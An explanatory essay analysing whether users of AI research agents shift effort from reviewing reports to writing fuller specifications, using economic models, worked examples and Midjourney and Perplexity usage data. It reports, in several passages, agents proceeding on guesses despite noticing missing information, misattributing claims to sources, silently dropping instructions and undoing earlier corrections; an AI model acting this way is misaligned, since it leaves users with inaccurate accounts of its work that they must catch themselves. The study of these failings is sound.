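# Delegating research to AI agents: does users' effort move from reviewing results to writing specifications, and what is a prompt then worth?

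## What does a user still have to do when an AI agent does the research?

A research agent is an AI system that plans, searches, reads, runs analyses and writes up results with little or no supervision. Most people encounter one as a "deep research" mode inside a chat product. The user types a request, waits, and gets a long report with citations. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all have such a mode. In the TWiT.tv podcast episode *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026), the host gave all four the same question and compared how long each took and how much cleanup its report needed. The agent does the searching and writing, but the user still has to explain what the report should contain and find out whether to trust it.

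Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether later school start times help teenagers sleep. She spends half a minute asking an agent for a literature review, and a quarter of an hour later she has thirty pages with 120 references. Doing it herself would have taken weeks. But she cannot use the review until she knows whether the agent found the main trials, whether the studies support the claims they are cited for, and whether it counted eleven-year-olds as teenagers. Reading the review will take her an hour or more, and checking the references much longer.

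### From short answers to delegated work

A research agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Further training on human feedback made these models follow instructions in plain language. Later models also became able to call outside tools such as search engines, databases and code interpreters (Feng and Liu, 2026, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*). A research agent uses these tools in a loop. It searches, reads the results, uses them to choose its next step, and continues until it has enough to write.

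A prompt is any input a user gives an AI model or agent, from one line to a long brief with files. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) uses the word just as broadly, to include hints, critiques and half-finished solutions. The specification is the part of a prompt that states the requirements for the result, such as scope, criteria, sources and format, and the student's one-line request included almost none.

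In an ordinary chat, a user can easily fix an answer that misses the point by rewording the question, because answers arrive in seconds and take seconds to read. With delegated research, getting the answer, reading it and trying again all take longer. OpenAI tells users that search gives a concise answer, typically within a few seconds, while deep research may take several minutes or more and produces a long summary with citations. The agent also makes many small choices along the way about what to look for and what to leave out, and the user mostly sees their combined effect at the end.

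### What research agents do in late 2026

According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a research task can take several minutes and has to run in the background. Google also offers a larger version, Deep Research Max, for long investigations that draw on hundreds of public web sources and a user's private files. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, one output can contain up to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), which is very roughly 49,000 English words. This is a maximum, not a typical length, but a report that long would take more than three hours just to read.

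Agents do a lot of work in a single run. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) reports that a single training attempt often involves several hundred searches. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several planning agents first explore outside sources and refine a research plan, called ResearchSpec. Other agents then investigate and draft one section each, in parallel, and a review of the assembled report guides local revisions. If a user has supplied only one line, the system fills in the rest of the brief itself.

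For now, someone still has to check the agent's reports, because they contain errors that a reader would not notice from the prose. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, broke research reports into single claims and compared each with the evidence the agent had retrieved. Strong systems could omit key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong source even while their scores stayed stable on rubrics, the checklists commonly used to grade such reports. Replacing only the component that writes the report cut hallucination (statements without support in the evidence) by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, so a large part of the problem arises in the writing step, and engineers can reduce it.

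### Four parts of the user's effort

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists the user's steps in order: describe the outcome, choose sources if necessary, edit the plan that the agent proposes, follow the run or interrupt it, and verify the finished report through its citations. OpenAI's guide *Deep research* (2025) adds the option of requesting another version with a different scope, audience or depth. The user's effort therefore goes into stating the request, waiting or supervising, reviewing, and correcting.

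Specification cost is the time and thought a user spends stating what she wants. Typing is the smallest part. The student has to decide which ages and countries interest her, whether to count sleep diaries as evidence or only wrist monitors, and whether she cares about grades as well as sleep. Her request is underspecified if she leaves out something she cares about and the agent has to guess it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last wordings of questions that three junior researchers had put to a research agent. The details missing from the first wordings were mostly scope (a period, place or population), precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer. The agents tested later in the study tended to fill such gaps from what they had learned in training, and often went ahead without asking even when they had recognised that something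 was missing.

Waiting is a small burden on the student if she can do something else in the meantime. Supervising takes attention, because she has to read the plan, watch which sources come up and interrupt when the search drifts. Supervising overlaps with stating the request, because amending a plan is also a way of saying what she wants. Google, for example, lets users amend a proposed plan over several turns before any research starts.

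Review effort, the time and thought a user spends reading, checking and judging a result, depends heavily on how thoroughly she checks. She can open the citations to see whether each study supports the sentence that cites it, but she would need to know some of the literature already to notice a study the agent missed. *Management as AI superpower*, a business-school professor's essay in One Useful Thing, cites GDPval, an OpenAI test that gave AI models and experienced professionals the same work tasks in fields from finance to medicine. The professionals took seven hours per task on average. The models took minutes, and experts then needed about an hour to check their output. A literature review with 120 references could easily take longer to check.

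A user can correct a report by hand or send it back to the agent. Sending it back starts iteration, in which the user reads a draft, asks for changes and reads again. The request is usually short, but the rereading may take longer because a revised report can differ from the old one in places the user did not mention. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found research agents unreliable at revising reports over several turns, so the student has reason to reread more than the paragraphs she complained about.

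### The claim, and two other ways it could go

The claim is that as results get longer and harder to review, users put more of their effort into one request and go through fewer rounds of reading and correcting. The idea is that an hour spent writing the request may save several rounds of review. If this shift goes far enough, it leads to a communication-heavy regime, where most of the user's effort goes into stating what she wants.

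Reducing the number of rounds is not enough to make stating the request take more of a user's time than review. Suppose the student used to write half-minute requests and go through three rounds, each with three hours of checking. Now she spends an hour on the brief and checks the result once. As the claim predicts, she spends longer on the request and goes through fewer rounds. Her total time falls from about nine hours to four, but three of those four hours are still review. For the request to take the larger share, checking would also have to become much faster, or she would have to do less of it.

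So however good the request, the user's main task might be checking and correcting what comes back. This is the review-heavy regime. Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) almost take it for granted in *Carnot*, writing that the human's job with a deep research system is "primarily to verify that the output is correct." In their example, an analyst asks for the top complaints about a company's products and receives a polished paragraph naming three causes. Before accepting it, a serious analyst has to read through the agent's record of its reasoning, if there is one, and perhaps redo parts of the analysis by hand. Programmers, who have worked with agents longer than most, give similar accounts. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), one developer described a role that "shifts from doing the steps to defining intent and reviewing", and some said they spent so much time testing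 and reviewing agents' work that they were looking for ways to automate it.

Users also have a reason to read an agent's work because they remain responsible for it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) studied the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and then surveyed developers in 2026. Agents had taken on much more of the intermediate work, but humans remained accountable. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a chapter of a Harvard handbook, tells researchers that more capable and autonomous agents call for more careful review.

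Users may instead cut effort at both ends, writing a short request and accepting what they get. Feng and Liu trace this habit to "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for programming in which the developer never looks at the changes, pastes error messages back without comment and mostly presses "Accept All". Karpathy meant it for throwaway prototypes. Feng and Liu argue that research cannot simply adopt the habit, because a buggy prototype wastes an afternoon while a flawed research claim can mislead a whole field. That is a good reason for researchers not to work this way, but they may still do so, since a wrong claim often harms someone other than the person who skipped the reading. The Kempner Institute also warns that fluent text invites too much trust. The effort of reviewing therefore gives users as clear a reason to stop reviewing as to write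 a better brief.

A single user may do all of these in a week, briefing an agent carefully for a thesis chapter and taking its word on which laptop to buy. Stating and reviewing can also overlap. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the new bottleneck in software is specification and verification together. It cites a study at BMW in which a model turned short task descriptions into test scenarios in under five minutes, often saving practitioners a full working day per feature. The practitioners still had to check that the scenarios expressed what they meant, so part of the effort of writing a specification became effort spent reviewing one, before the work began instead of after it.

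### How close published work comes to the claim

The closest published answer is in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. Participants gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI rigid, exhaustive instructions. One participant required the AI to check in at least once a day with a list of what it had learned and where it was stuck. Petridis and colleagues argue that when results take hours to arrive, users can't quickly prompt, look and adjust, so they have to anticipate ambiguities and errors.

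That argument reaches the claim's conclusion from a different premise, that the wait for results makes iteration impractical. The study's participants gave another reason for writing so much, which was that they doubted an AI system could infer what they meant. That doubt could fade as systems improve. For research reports, the wait looks like the weaker explanation, because many runs finish in minutes and it is checking the results that takes hours. Nobody ran the briefs written for the study, so it cannot show whether people who write long briefs go through fewer rounds.

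One Useful Thing starts from review, arguing that as evaluating results takes longer, "the value of being good at delegation increases." That skill includes giving feedback and judging drafts quickly, as well as writing clear instructions, and the essay counts the ability to generate several versions and throw most of them away as an advantage of AI. One reader objected in the comments that the essay still treats iteration too much as waste, because evaluating a result always made them rethink the plan. If that experience is common, a user who skips the rounds of review misses insights that could not have been in the original brief.

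None of these works connects the two halves of the claim by treating the burden of review as the reason users write a single, fuller request. That link is an inference from economic models and from studies of prompting, delegation and checking that were designed to answer other questions. Even if it holds, it describes where users' effort goes, not what the effort achieves. Pass points out that a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt irrelevant or even harmful. Prompt value, meaning how much easier a given result is to obtain from the same model with the prompt than without it, therefore has to be measured separately from the hours spent writing the prompt.

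## Why would costly review favour a single well-specified request?

The more a user tells an AI system about what she wants, the closer the result is likely to be, but explaining takes time. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this trade-off mathematically. The model explains how much a user will communicate, but it doesn't include the effort of reviewing results. Arguing from this model that users should put everything into one request requires adding that effort separately.

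### How much to tell the AI

In the model, many users want the same kind of task done, such as writing an abstract or a news article, but each has her own preference about the result. A single number, θ, represents this preference, which could be the length of the abstract or the political leaning of the article. Preferences follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The AI has learned this distribution from its training, but not where any particular user falls on it. If a user tells it nothing about her preference, it produces the output that suits the average user, μ.

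She can also send a signal, which is a noisy version of θ with noise variance v. The AI combines the signal with what it knows about the population, using Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on new evidence:

output = [σ² / (σ² + v)] × signal + [v / (σ² + v)] × μ

The more precise the signal, the more weight it gets. The user chooses the precision that minimises her total loss:

loss = fidelity error + λ × information shared

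Fidelity error is the expected squared distance between the output and θ, and λ is the effort of communicating one unit of information. Castro and colleagues measure information as mutual information, the amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the user's preference, which here equals ½ ln(1 + σ²/v). Each halving of the remaining variance therefore takes the same effort, but removes less error than the one before. Stating θ exactly would take infinite effort, so a rational user of the AI always stops short of a complete description. Her alternative is to do the task by hand, which takes a fixed effort, Γ, and gives her exactly what she wants.

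Users fall into three groups, depending on how unusual their preferences are. With σ = 1, λ = 1 and Γ = 1.4, a user within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average accepts the default without comment. For a user two standard deviations away, the default would mean an error of 4, so she spends 0.76 on communication and reduces the error to 0.36. Only users more than about four standard deviations away do the work by hand. Users just inside the first group end up furthest from what they wanted, with an error close to 0.75, because the default suits them just well enough that correcting it isn't worth the effort.

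When everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than people's preferences do, and the gap widens as communicating those preferences takes more effort. For the doctoral student who wants a review on school start times, a half-minute request makes sense where she wants what most people asking that question would want, and her effort should go into the points where she differs from them.

### Why the model cannot settle the matter

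Castro and colleagues model the whole interaction as one step. The signal stands for the prompt, the conversation that follows and any manual edits, which matter only for the information they give the AI. The user keeps whatever the AI returns, and reading it takes her no effort. In the model, an hour spent writing a brief is therefore equivalent to an hour of back-and-forth that conveys the same information.

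When review takes more effort, it favours a fuller request only if stating a requirement in advance still takes little effort while finding out from a draft that it is missing takes a lot. Raising λ to represent the extra time every exchange takes when answers are long has the opposite effect, because users in the model then share less and accept the default more often.

Two other economic models of prompting don't separate these costs either. *Revealing Risk Preferences Through AI Prompting Effort* (Toney, Lubiani and Okunade, 2026) describes a person who divides limited attention between doing a task herself and prompting an AI that sometimes performs badly. Prompting helps most when things go wrong, so a risk-averse person puts more into it than someone who cares only about the average outcome. But the paper's measure of effort includes both careful wording and repeated follow-ups, so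 it doesn't separate effort made before the first draft from effort made after it. *Economics of Prompting AI* (2026) addresses the different problem of how strongly a user should stress a task's importance to a model whose response she can't predict.

### Paying for every attempt

Review does appear in calculations of whether AI saves time. An appendix to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, imagines an expert who runs a model, reviews the output and runs it again if she isn't satisfied. If a run takes M minutes, a review takes R minutes and each attempt succeeds with probability w, she needs 1/w attempts on average. Her expected total is

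(M + R) / w

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's version. That review time is well above the hour given in the One Useful Thing essay. GPT-5's version beat the human expert's 39% of the time. If each run takes four or five minutes, the formula gives a total of about 291 minutes for running, reviewing and retrying, so the expert works 1.39 times as fast as she would alone. Without review and retries, she would work 90 times as fast.

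By this formula, a better prompt saves more time when reviews are long. Suppose extra detail raised the success rate from 39% to 50%. The expected total would fall from 291 minutes to 227, so the user could spend up to an hour adding that detail and still save time. If a review took ten minutes instead of 109, the same improvement would save only eight minutes.

*The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a programmer's blog post, uses nearly the same arithmetic. It adds the fee to the time spent writing a prompt, waiting and checking, then divides the total by the success rate times the time the task takes by hand. If the result is above 1, using the AI wastes time. In the post's example, each attempt at a 45-minute task takes five minutes of prompting, one of waiting and five of checking. The fraction is 0.49 if half the attempts work and 1.22 if only a fifth do. The post treats prompt-writing time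 as almost negligible, yet by the fifth attempt the user has spent 25 minutes on prompts, time she could have put into a single one.

Neither calculation lets the user choose how much to spend on raising the success rate.

### An illustration with ten requirements

The numbers in this example are invented. The student has ten requirements for the agent's report, such as the age range, the countries and the acceptable ways of measuring sleep. The report is usable only if it meets all ten. Each requirement takes three minutes to state, and the agent guesses each one she leaves out correctly with probability 0.8. She states s of them, and reviewing the report takes R minutes.

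**Case 1: the review only says pass or fail.** If the report fails, the agent starts afresh with the same request. The chance that it guesses all the unstated requirements correctly is 0.8^(10−s), so the expected cost in minutes is

3s + R / 0.8^(10−s)

If the student states no requirements, only 11% of reports pass and she needs about nine reviews on average. Each requirement she states cuts the expected number of reviews by a fifth. If a review takes two minutes, this saves little time, and her best choice is to state one requirement, for a total of about 17.9 minutes. If a review takes 30 minutes, she should state all ten, for a total of 60 minutes, compared with 279 if she states none. Stating all ten becomes the best choice once a review takes more than 12 minutes.

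These are averages, and the spread matters too. If she states nothing, she has a one-in-ten chance of still having no usable report after twenty reviews. The risk-averse person Toney and colleagues describe would switch to the full request sooner.

**Case 2: the review shows what is wrong, and one corrected draft fixes it.** The student now states an omitted requirement only if the agent guessed it wrongly. This happens a fifth of the time, so each omission costs her 0.6 minutes on average instead of three. She also has to review the second draft, if she needs one. The expected cost is

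3s + R + 0.6(10−s) + R(1 − 0.8^(10−s))

Her best choice is now to state either all ten requirements or none. Stating the first lowers the chance of needing a second draft only from 89% to 87%, while stating the tenth lowers it from 20% to zero. With 30-minute reviews, the task takes 68 minutes if she states five requirements, 62.8 if she states none and 60 if she states all ten. Stating all ten is best only when a review takes more than about 27 minutes.

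| Length of a review | Case 1: best number to state | Case 1: total | Case 2: best number to state | Case 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 17.9 minutes | 0 | 9.8 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 39.5 minutes | 0 | 24.9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 50 minutes | 0 | 43.9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 60 minutes | 10 | 60 minutes |

In Case 2, the student has to read the first draft whatever she wrote in the request, so a fuller request can save her only the second reading. If the first review takes 30 minutes but checking the corrected draft takes only ten, stating nothing takes 44.9 minutes, compared with 60 for the full request. The 27-minute threshold therefore applies to the second review, and even a very long report doesn't justify a long brief if the student can check the corrections quickly.

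Even where the full request is the better choice, review can take up most of her time, as in the earlier example with three hours of checking. Stating all ten requirements takes 30 minutes, however long the report is. Where the full request is the better choice in Case 1, it therefore takes more of her time than the review only if a review lasts between 12 and 30 minutes. In Case 2 the range is 27 to 30 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that review also limits the speedup, which can't exceed the time a task takes by hand divided by the total time spent specifying, waiting and checking. On the GDPval figures, review alone limits GPT-5 to a speedup of 3.6, even if every draft passes.

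### Does one corrected draft fix it?

Reviewing a research report is usually closer to Case 2. If the student sees that the agent counted eleven-year-olds as teenagers, she knows what to tell it. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge in a footnote to *GDPval* that their retry formula is too harsh, because a professional would adjust the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), another economic model, finds that checked delegation takes less effort when a user can repair part of a faulty result without redoing all of it.

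The second half of Case 2 is less certain. Chen and colleagues gave five research agents from 2025 simulated user feedback on their own reports. The agents made about nine in ten of the requested changes. But when the feedback identified one missing point, the revision weakened or dropped, on average, 31% of the points the earlier draft had covered. After this feedback, four of the five agents produced reports that covered less overall than their originals. Later revisions could also undo earlier corrections. One agent satisfied 90% of the feedback after its first revision, but only 66% of all the feedback it had received by its third.

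Revisions that introduce new errors favour the full request. Suppose half of all revisions in Case 2 do so and therefore require another round. The expected number of extra reviews doubles, and the review time above which full specification is the better choice falls from 27 minutes to about 13. A ten-minute check of the corrections is also no longer safe.

In the same experiments, the agents improved their reports more, and broke less, when the feedback listed several missing points at once. One thorough reading followed by one complete list of corrections should therefore work better than a string of small requests. When Chen and colleagues gave the revisions to a separate editing model, the share of earlier content that OpenAI's agent lost fell from about 30% to 11%, though its citations still became less accurate. If developers can stop revisions from damaging reports, users will have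 less reason to put everything into the first request.

### Does the user know her requirements?

The example assumes that the student could list all ten requirements before she saw a draft. Petridis and colleagues point to earlier research in which people often began with an ill-defined sense of what they needed, especially for complex tasks. Suppose she can name seven in advance and will recognise the other three only when a draft gets them wrong. With 30-minute reviews in Case 2, a request stating all seven takes 67.4 minutes on average, including reviews, because there is still about an even chance that she will need a second draft. A request stating none takes 62.8 minutes. The longer request now takes less time overall only if each review lasts more than about 42 minutes, up from 27.

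In Case 1 she should still state all seven, because otherwise she would need many more reviews. Her uncertainty about what she wants therefore weakens the argument mainly where drafts are informative, which is also where she would learn something from reading one.

### Does the agent do what the request says?

A long request helps only if the agent follows it, and agents follow instructions less reliably when given many at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on constraints that a program could check. Even the strongest model's success rate fell below 50% with seven constraints. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that models followed about 96% of instructions when given one at a time. With twenty at once, a Claude Sonnet model followed 60% and GPT-5-mini followed 20%. Nothing alerts the user when a model drops an instruction,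 so she still has to check each requirement she stated.

More recent results are better for the strongest models. In *LIFT* (2026), adding constraints elsewhere in a long document reduced GPT-5.5's performance by at most 1.5% per step and Kimi K3's by almost nothing, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano's fell by 5.5%. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because small lapses add up when a report has to meet every requirement. A model that follows each of seven instructions 90% of the time will follow all seven only 48% of the time.

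In the example, if the agent follows each stated requirement 96% of the time, a report meets all ten only 66% of the time, even after a full request. In Case 1, the full request is still the best choice with 30-minute reviews, but the time it takes rises from 60 minutes to 75. In Case 2, the threshold rises from 27 minutes to about 45, because the student will often need a second draft anyway.

Reports can also fail for reasons unrelated to the request. Graders judged 89% of the GDPval tasks to be well specified, yet GPT-5 beat the expert's work only 39% of the time. Beating an expert is harder than producing usable work, but the result still shows that a complete brief doesn't guarantee a good report. Suppose half of all drafts contain some flaw that no request could have prevented, such as a claim attributed to the wrong study. In Case 1 every failed attempt still requires a full review,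 so preventing the avoidable failures matters more, and the review time at which full specification becomes worthwhile falls from 12 minutes to six. In Case 2 the student will probably need a second draft whatever she writes, so full specification helps less and the threshold doubles to about 54 minutes.

### Are runs free, and is a review always the same length?

The example ignores the agent's running time, which is nearly right for short runs but less so for longer work. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), each complete analysis took roughly ten hours, including some time spent waiting for usage limits to reset. If a researcher finds a misunderstanding at the end of such a run, correcting it can take up the next day as well.

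A second draft also means waiting, which strengthens the case for a full request. If the student would spend ten minutes to avoid the wait, the Case 2 threshold falls from 27 minutes of review to 17. Cheap runs help if software can reject bad drafts before she sees them; otherwise she still has to review what they produce. In the physics project, AI models reviewed each phase of the work, and a phase typically passed after one or two rounds. But a model can check a draft against the student's requirements only if it has them, so stating them helps here too.

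In Lijo's model, a user also checks longer when she expects more errors, but the time grows only with the logarithm of the error rate. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, cutting the error rate from 40% to 4% shortens checking by about 11.5 minutes, provided that errors are harmful enough for her to keep checking. A fuller request could therefore shorten the first review as well as make a second one less likely. This reduction depends on her knowing that the drafts have improved, and she could also spend less time reviewing simply because she trusts them.

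### Are the agent's guesses independent?

The formula for Case 1 assumes that attempts are independent. But an agent that counts eleven-year-olds as teenagers in one report will probably do so in the next, in which case running it again does not help.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models guess some unstated requirements much more reliably than others. They wrote prompts that left out some of 60 plausible requirements and measured how often the models met the missing ones anyway. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 71% for requirements about format and 23% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess better, but the unevenness is likely to remain because some preferences are much more common than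 others.

Suppose the agent always guesses the same eight of the student's requirements correctly and gets the other two wrong, so the average is still 0.8. In Case 1, a request that omits either of those two will never succeed, however often she repeats it. If she knows which two they are, she can state them in six minutes and review the report once, for a total of 36 minutes with 30-minute reviews. If she doesn't know, she can state all ten and review once, which takes 60 minutes. In Case 2, she can also wait for the first draft to expose the two errors and then correct them, which takes 66. Knowing which two the agent gets wrong saves her 24 minutes compared with stating all ten, while the choice between a full request and a correction changes the total by only six.

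Selecting which requirements to state also keeps unnecessary instructions out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as they added requirements to a prompt. When they instead searched for the requirements that a model needed stated, the prompts became 43% shorter and performance improved. But such a selection can go out of date when the model is updated. Large drops in performance after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

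Guesses within one report may also be right or wrong together. An agent that understands why the student wants the review might get the age range, the outcomes and the kinds of study all right. In the extreme case, where all ten guesses are right together 80% of the time, stating no requirements takes only 37.5 minutes in Case 1 with 30-minute reviews, compared with 60 for the full list. A sentence about the purpose of the review may be worth more than several of the requirements it replaces if it brings the agent closer to this case.

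## Do users write fuller requests when each attempt costs more?

The arithmetic of retries shows what a user should do to save time, but people may behave differently. To find out, researchers need a case in which the cost of an attempt rose while little else changed. The closest one comes from AI image generators, whose users describe a picture in words, look at the result and often try again. In 2023, one of the most popular generators ended free trials for new users.

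### The end of Midjourney's free trial

Midjourney ended its free trials in late March 2023. Wang and Lee (2026), in *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, studied how this changed prompting. They used more than 1.8 million prompts from Midjourney and BlueWillow, another image generator, which served as the comparison.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which estimates from the comparison platform what would have happened without the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Midjourney users rewrote their prompt in 40% of attempts before the change and 48% after it. Some of that rise could come from users in general getting better at prompting. If the share on BlueWillow rose from 40% to 43% over the same weeks, the method subtracts those three points as the background trend and attributes the other five to the new cost. This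 works only if the two platforms would otherwise have changed at the same pace.

Wang and Lee distinguish users who keep asking for more variants, hoping to get a better picture by chance, from users who reword the prompt to get more control over the next picture. Repeated generation resembles Case 1 of the school-start example, where the student reruns the same request after every failure. Rewording is closer to Case 2, where she tells the agent what was wrong.

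When attempts began to cost money, users refined more and relied less on repeated generation. They wrote more precise prompts and explored a narrower range of pictures. They kept repeated generation mostly for the later stages, when the prompt already specified most of the picture. Some ways of refining cost more than generating variants, so saving money can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Lee think users wanted more control.

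The change was small. *Show the cost of each AI prompt*, a Science Says newsletter summary of the research, reports that more than 61,000 users spent 5% more time writing prompts and 8% less time generating variants of the same image. That 5% would add a second and a half to a half-minute request like the student's. Heavy users changed their behavior more.

Users also didn't move to a single request. According to Wang and Lee, they redirected their search more often after the change and experimented more. They mostly made guided revisions instead of repeating requests blindly. These findings support one half of the claim about research agents, that people put more into a request when each attempt costs more, but not the other half, that they go through fewer rounds of reviewing and correcting.

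The end of a free trial also changes who is using the product. If the people who left were mainly those who typed a few words and pressed the button again, the average prompt would improve even if everyone who stayed prompted as before. But the effect was stronger among heavy users, and casual visitors are the most likely to leave, which suggests that departures don't explain all of the improvement. Midjourney also didn't stop the trials because of how people prompted, which makes it easier to attribute the change in prompts to the end of the trials. A news report on techyes quotes its chief executive, David Holz, as saying the reason was an influx of new users.

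### What users learn from a glance

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) observed in *Human Learning by Model Feedback* that Midjourney users often need several tries and revise the prompt after seeing each picture. Lin (2025) measured the value of that feedback in *Learning to Prompt*. Until August 2024, people could use Midjourney only through a public channel on the messaging platform Discord, so Lin could follow the same person from one prompt to the next. The sample contains 500 committed users, about 1.16 million prompts and 95,545 sessions (runs of closely related prompts from one person).

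In Lin's example of a typical sequence, a user asks for "Cat", then adds a blue shirt, changes the shirt to green, repeats that prompt unchanged, gives the cat a coffee and finally swaps the coffee for a soda. The six prompts take nine minutes. Across the data, prompts grew longer within a session and increasingly resembled the last one. Users tended to adjust the words that most affected the picture before minor ones.

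Lin models this as a sequential search, borrowing from economic theories of how shoppers look for a product. The user has beliefs about how good a picture each possible prompt would produce. She submits the most promising one, looks at the result and updates her beliefs. A disappointing picture lowers her expectations of similar prompts as well. In simplified form, she continues as long as

expected improvement on the best picture so far > search cost

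The search cost includes the fee, the wait, and the effort of writing the prompt and judging the picture. If any of these rises, the user stops sooner. But because the model adds them together, it can't predict whether longer reviews would lead a user to spend more time on her first prompt or settle for a worse result.

Lin then used the estimated model to simulate users who can't learn from the pictures they see. They write all their prompts at the start, based only on their initial beliefs, and Midjourney runs them in order. They need 313% more prompts to get results as good as those in the data, so a session of ten prompts becomes one of about 41.

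That is a strong argument for iteration when checking a result takes almost no time. The user in the cat example could try coffee or soda and see, which was probably quicker than deciding in advance. This doesn't work for a research report, which takes much longer to review. Six looks at a picture take perhaps half a minute, while six reviews at GDPval's average of 109 minutes would take almost eleven hours, longer than doing the task by hand.

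The simulated users write many separate guesses rather than one fuller prompt, so the simulation doesn't show that a single detailed request is four times worse. Someone also has to look at the result of every guess. If each look took an hour, learning from the previous one would save even more time, because it would avoid about three-quarters of the looks. When checking takes longer, each round of feedback is therefore more valuable, but it is harder to fit in many rounds. For the student, this favours reading one draft thoroughly over commissioning several versions of the review and choosing among them.

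People who send only one request don't necessarily write a detailed one. At least half of the sessions in Lin's data had only one prompt, even though trying again was quick. Some of those users got what they wanted, and others gave up because the result was so bad. We therefore can't tell much about how well people specified a request from how often they stop after one.

Users also changed their wording when the model improved. After Midjourney moved from version 3 to version 4, they used fewer words such as "realistic" and "detailed", because the new version produced realistic, detailed pictures by default. They used more words about colour and photography, which version 4 handled better. Lin ran old prompts on the new version and new prompts on the old one, then compared descriptions of the pictures. Changes in the prompts accounted for 73% of the shift in the pictures, the better model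 for 20% and the combination of the two for the rest. Some of that 73% may reflect people wanting different pictures, since they were not repeating a fixed task.

Part of the move towards more careful prompts after Midjourney's free trials ended could be a response to a new model that followed prompts better. Midjourney released version 5 on 15 March 2023, about two weeks before the trials stopped, and trial users never had access to it, according to the report on techyes. A comparison with BlueWillow removes trends that the two platforms share, but not the effect of a new model on Midjourney alone.

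### The same request to a search engine and an agent

Data from Perplexity, an AI search company, come closer to delegated research. Its Search product answers a question in seconds with a short cited text. Computer, an agent it launched in February 2026, can browse, run code and create documents on its own, and people use it most often for research and analysis. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares the two products over Computer's first three months. The researchers identified people who had opened a session in each product with nearly identical messages, differing in little more than punctuation and spacing. They drew 10,000 such pairs of sessions from 8,357 users, keeping only Computer sessions in which the agent did more than look things up.

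Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, or about five minutes per message, while Search worked for 33 seconds per session. The median was nine minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. Computer sessions contained more messages, 5.3 on average compared with 2.8 for Search, although they should have contained fewer if longer runs pushed people towards a single request.

The researchers had a language model classify what people asked for in their follow-up messages, using 1,000 pairs in which both sessions went beyond the first message.

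| Type of follow-up | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the result | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| New subtask | 17.0% | 16.5% |
| Addition to the result | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Revision | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Verification | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Supplying data | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Confirmation, change of format or retry | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Unclassified | 3.5% | 4.3% |

The paper describes this as a shift towards verification and extension, but no category's share of follow-ups changes by more than two percentage points. The number of follow-ups changed more, from an average of 7.1 per session with Search to 8.4 with Computer. Messages asking for a revision or a check rose from about 1.7 to 2.1 per session. Many of the others asked for additional work, so a longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean the agent got the request wrong. Plain retries fell from 1.4% of follow-ups to 0.7%, which fits the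 decline in repeated generation on Midjourney.

### Did first requests grow longer?

Perplexity's comparison can't answer this question because it includes only pairs whose first messages were nearly the same. That makes sense for comparing how the two products handle the same task, but it excludes anyone who wrote a short question for Search and a full brief for Computer, which is the behaviour the claim predicts.

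The paper reports that users typed more text over a whole Computer session, a median of 652 characters compared with 448 for Search. It interprets this as a sign that delegating a whole workflow requires more scoping at the start. But opening messages were nearly the same length in both, so the extra text must have come almost entirely from follow-ups. Individual messages probably weren't longer either, since Computer sessions averaged nearly twice as many messages but had only 46% more text at the median.

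The researchers expected more scoping because of their economic model. In it, a task with s steps costs the user

f + m × s

where f is a fixed cost per task and m is the cost of each step. An agent has a higher f than a chat product, because the user has to specify the objective and review the output, but a lower m, because the agent carries out the steps. The agent is cheaper once a task has more than this many steps:

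(f for the agent − f for chat) / (m for chat − m for the agent)

In the paper's numerical example, the agent has a fixed cost of 18 and a cost of 1 per step, while the alternative has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 17 per step. The agent is therefore the better choice for anything longer than 1.06 steps.

The model treats review as fixed, which assumes that a thirty-page report takes no longer to check than a two-page one. If each step also added 8 units of checking to the agent's side of this example, the threshold would double to about 2.1 steps. If it added 16, the agent's total would never be lower. The model also combines specification and review in f, so it can't represent a user who does more of one to reduce the other.

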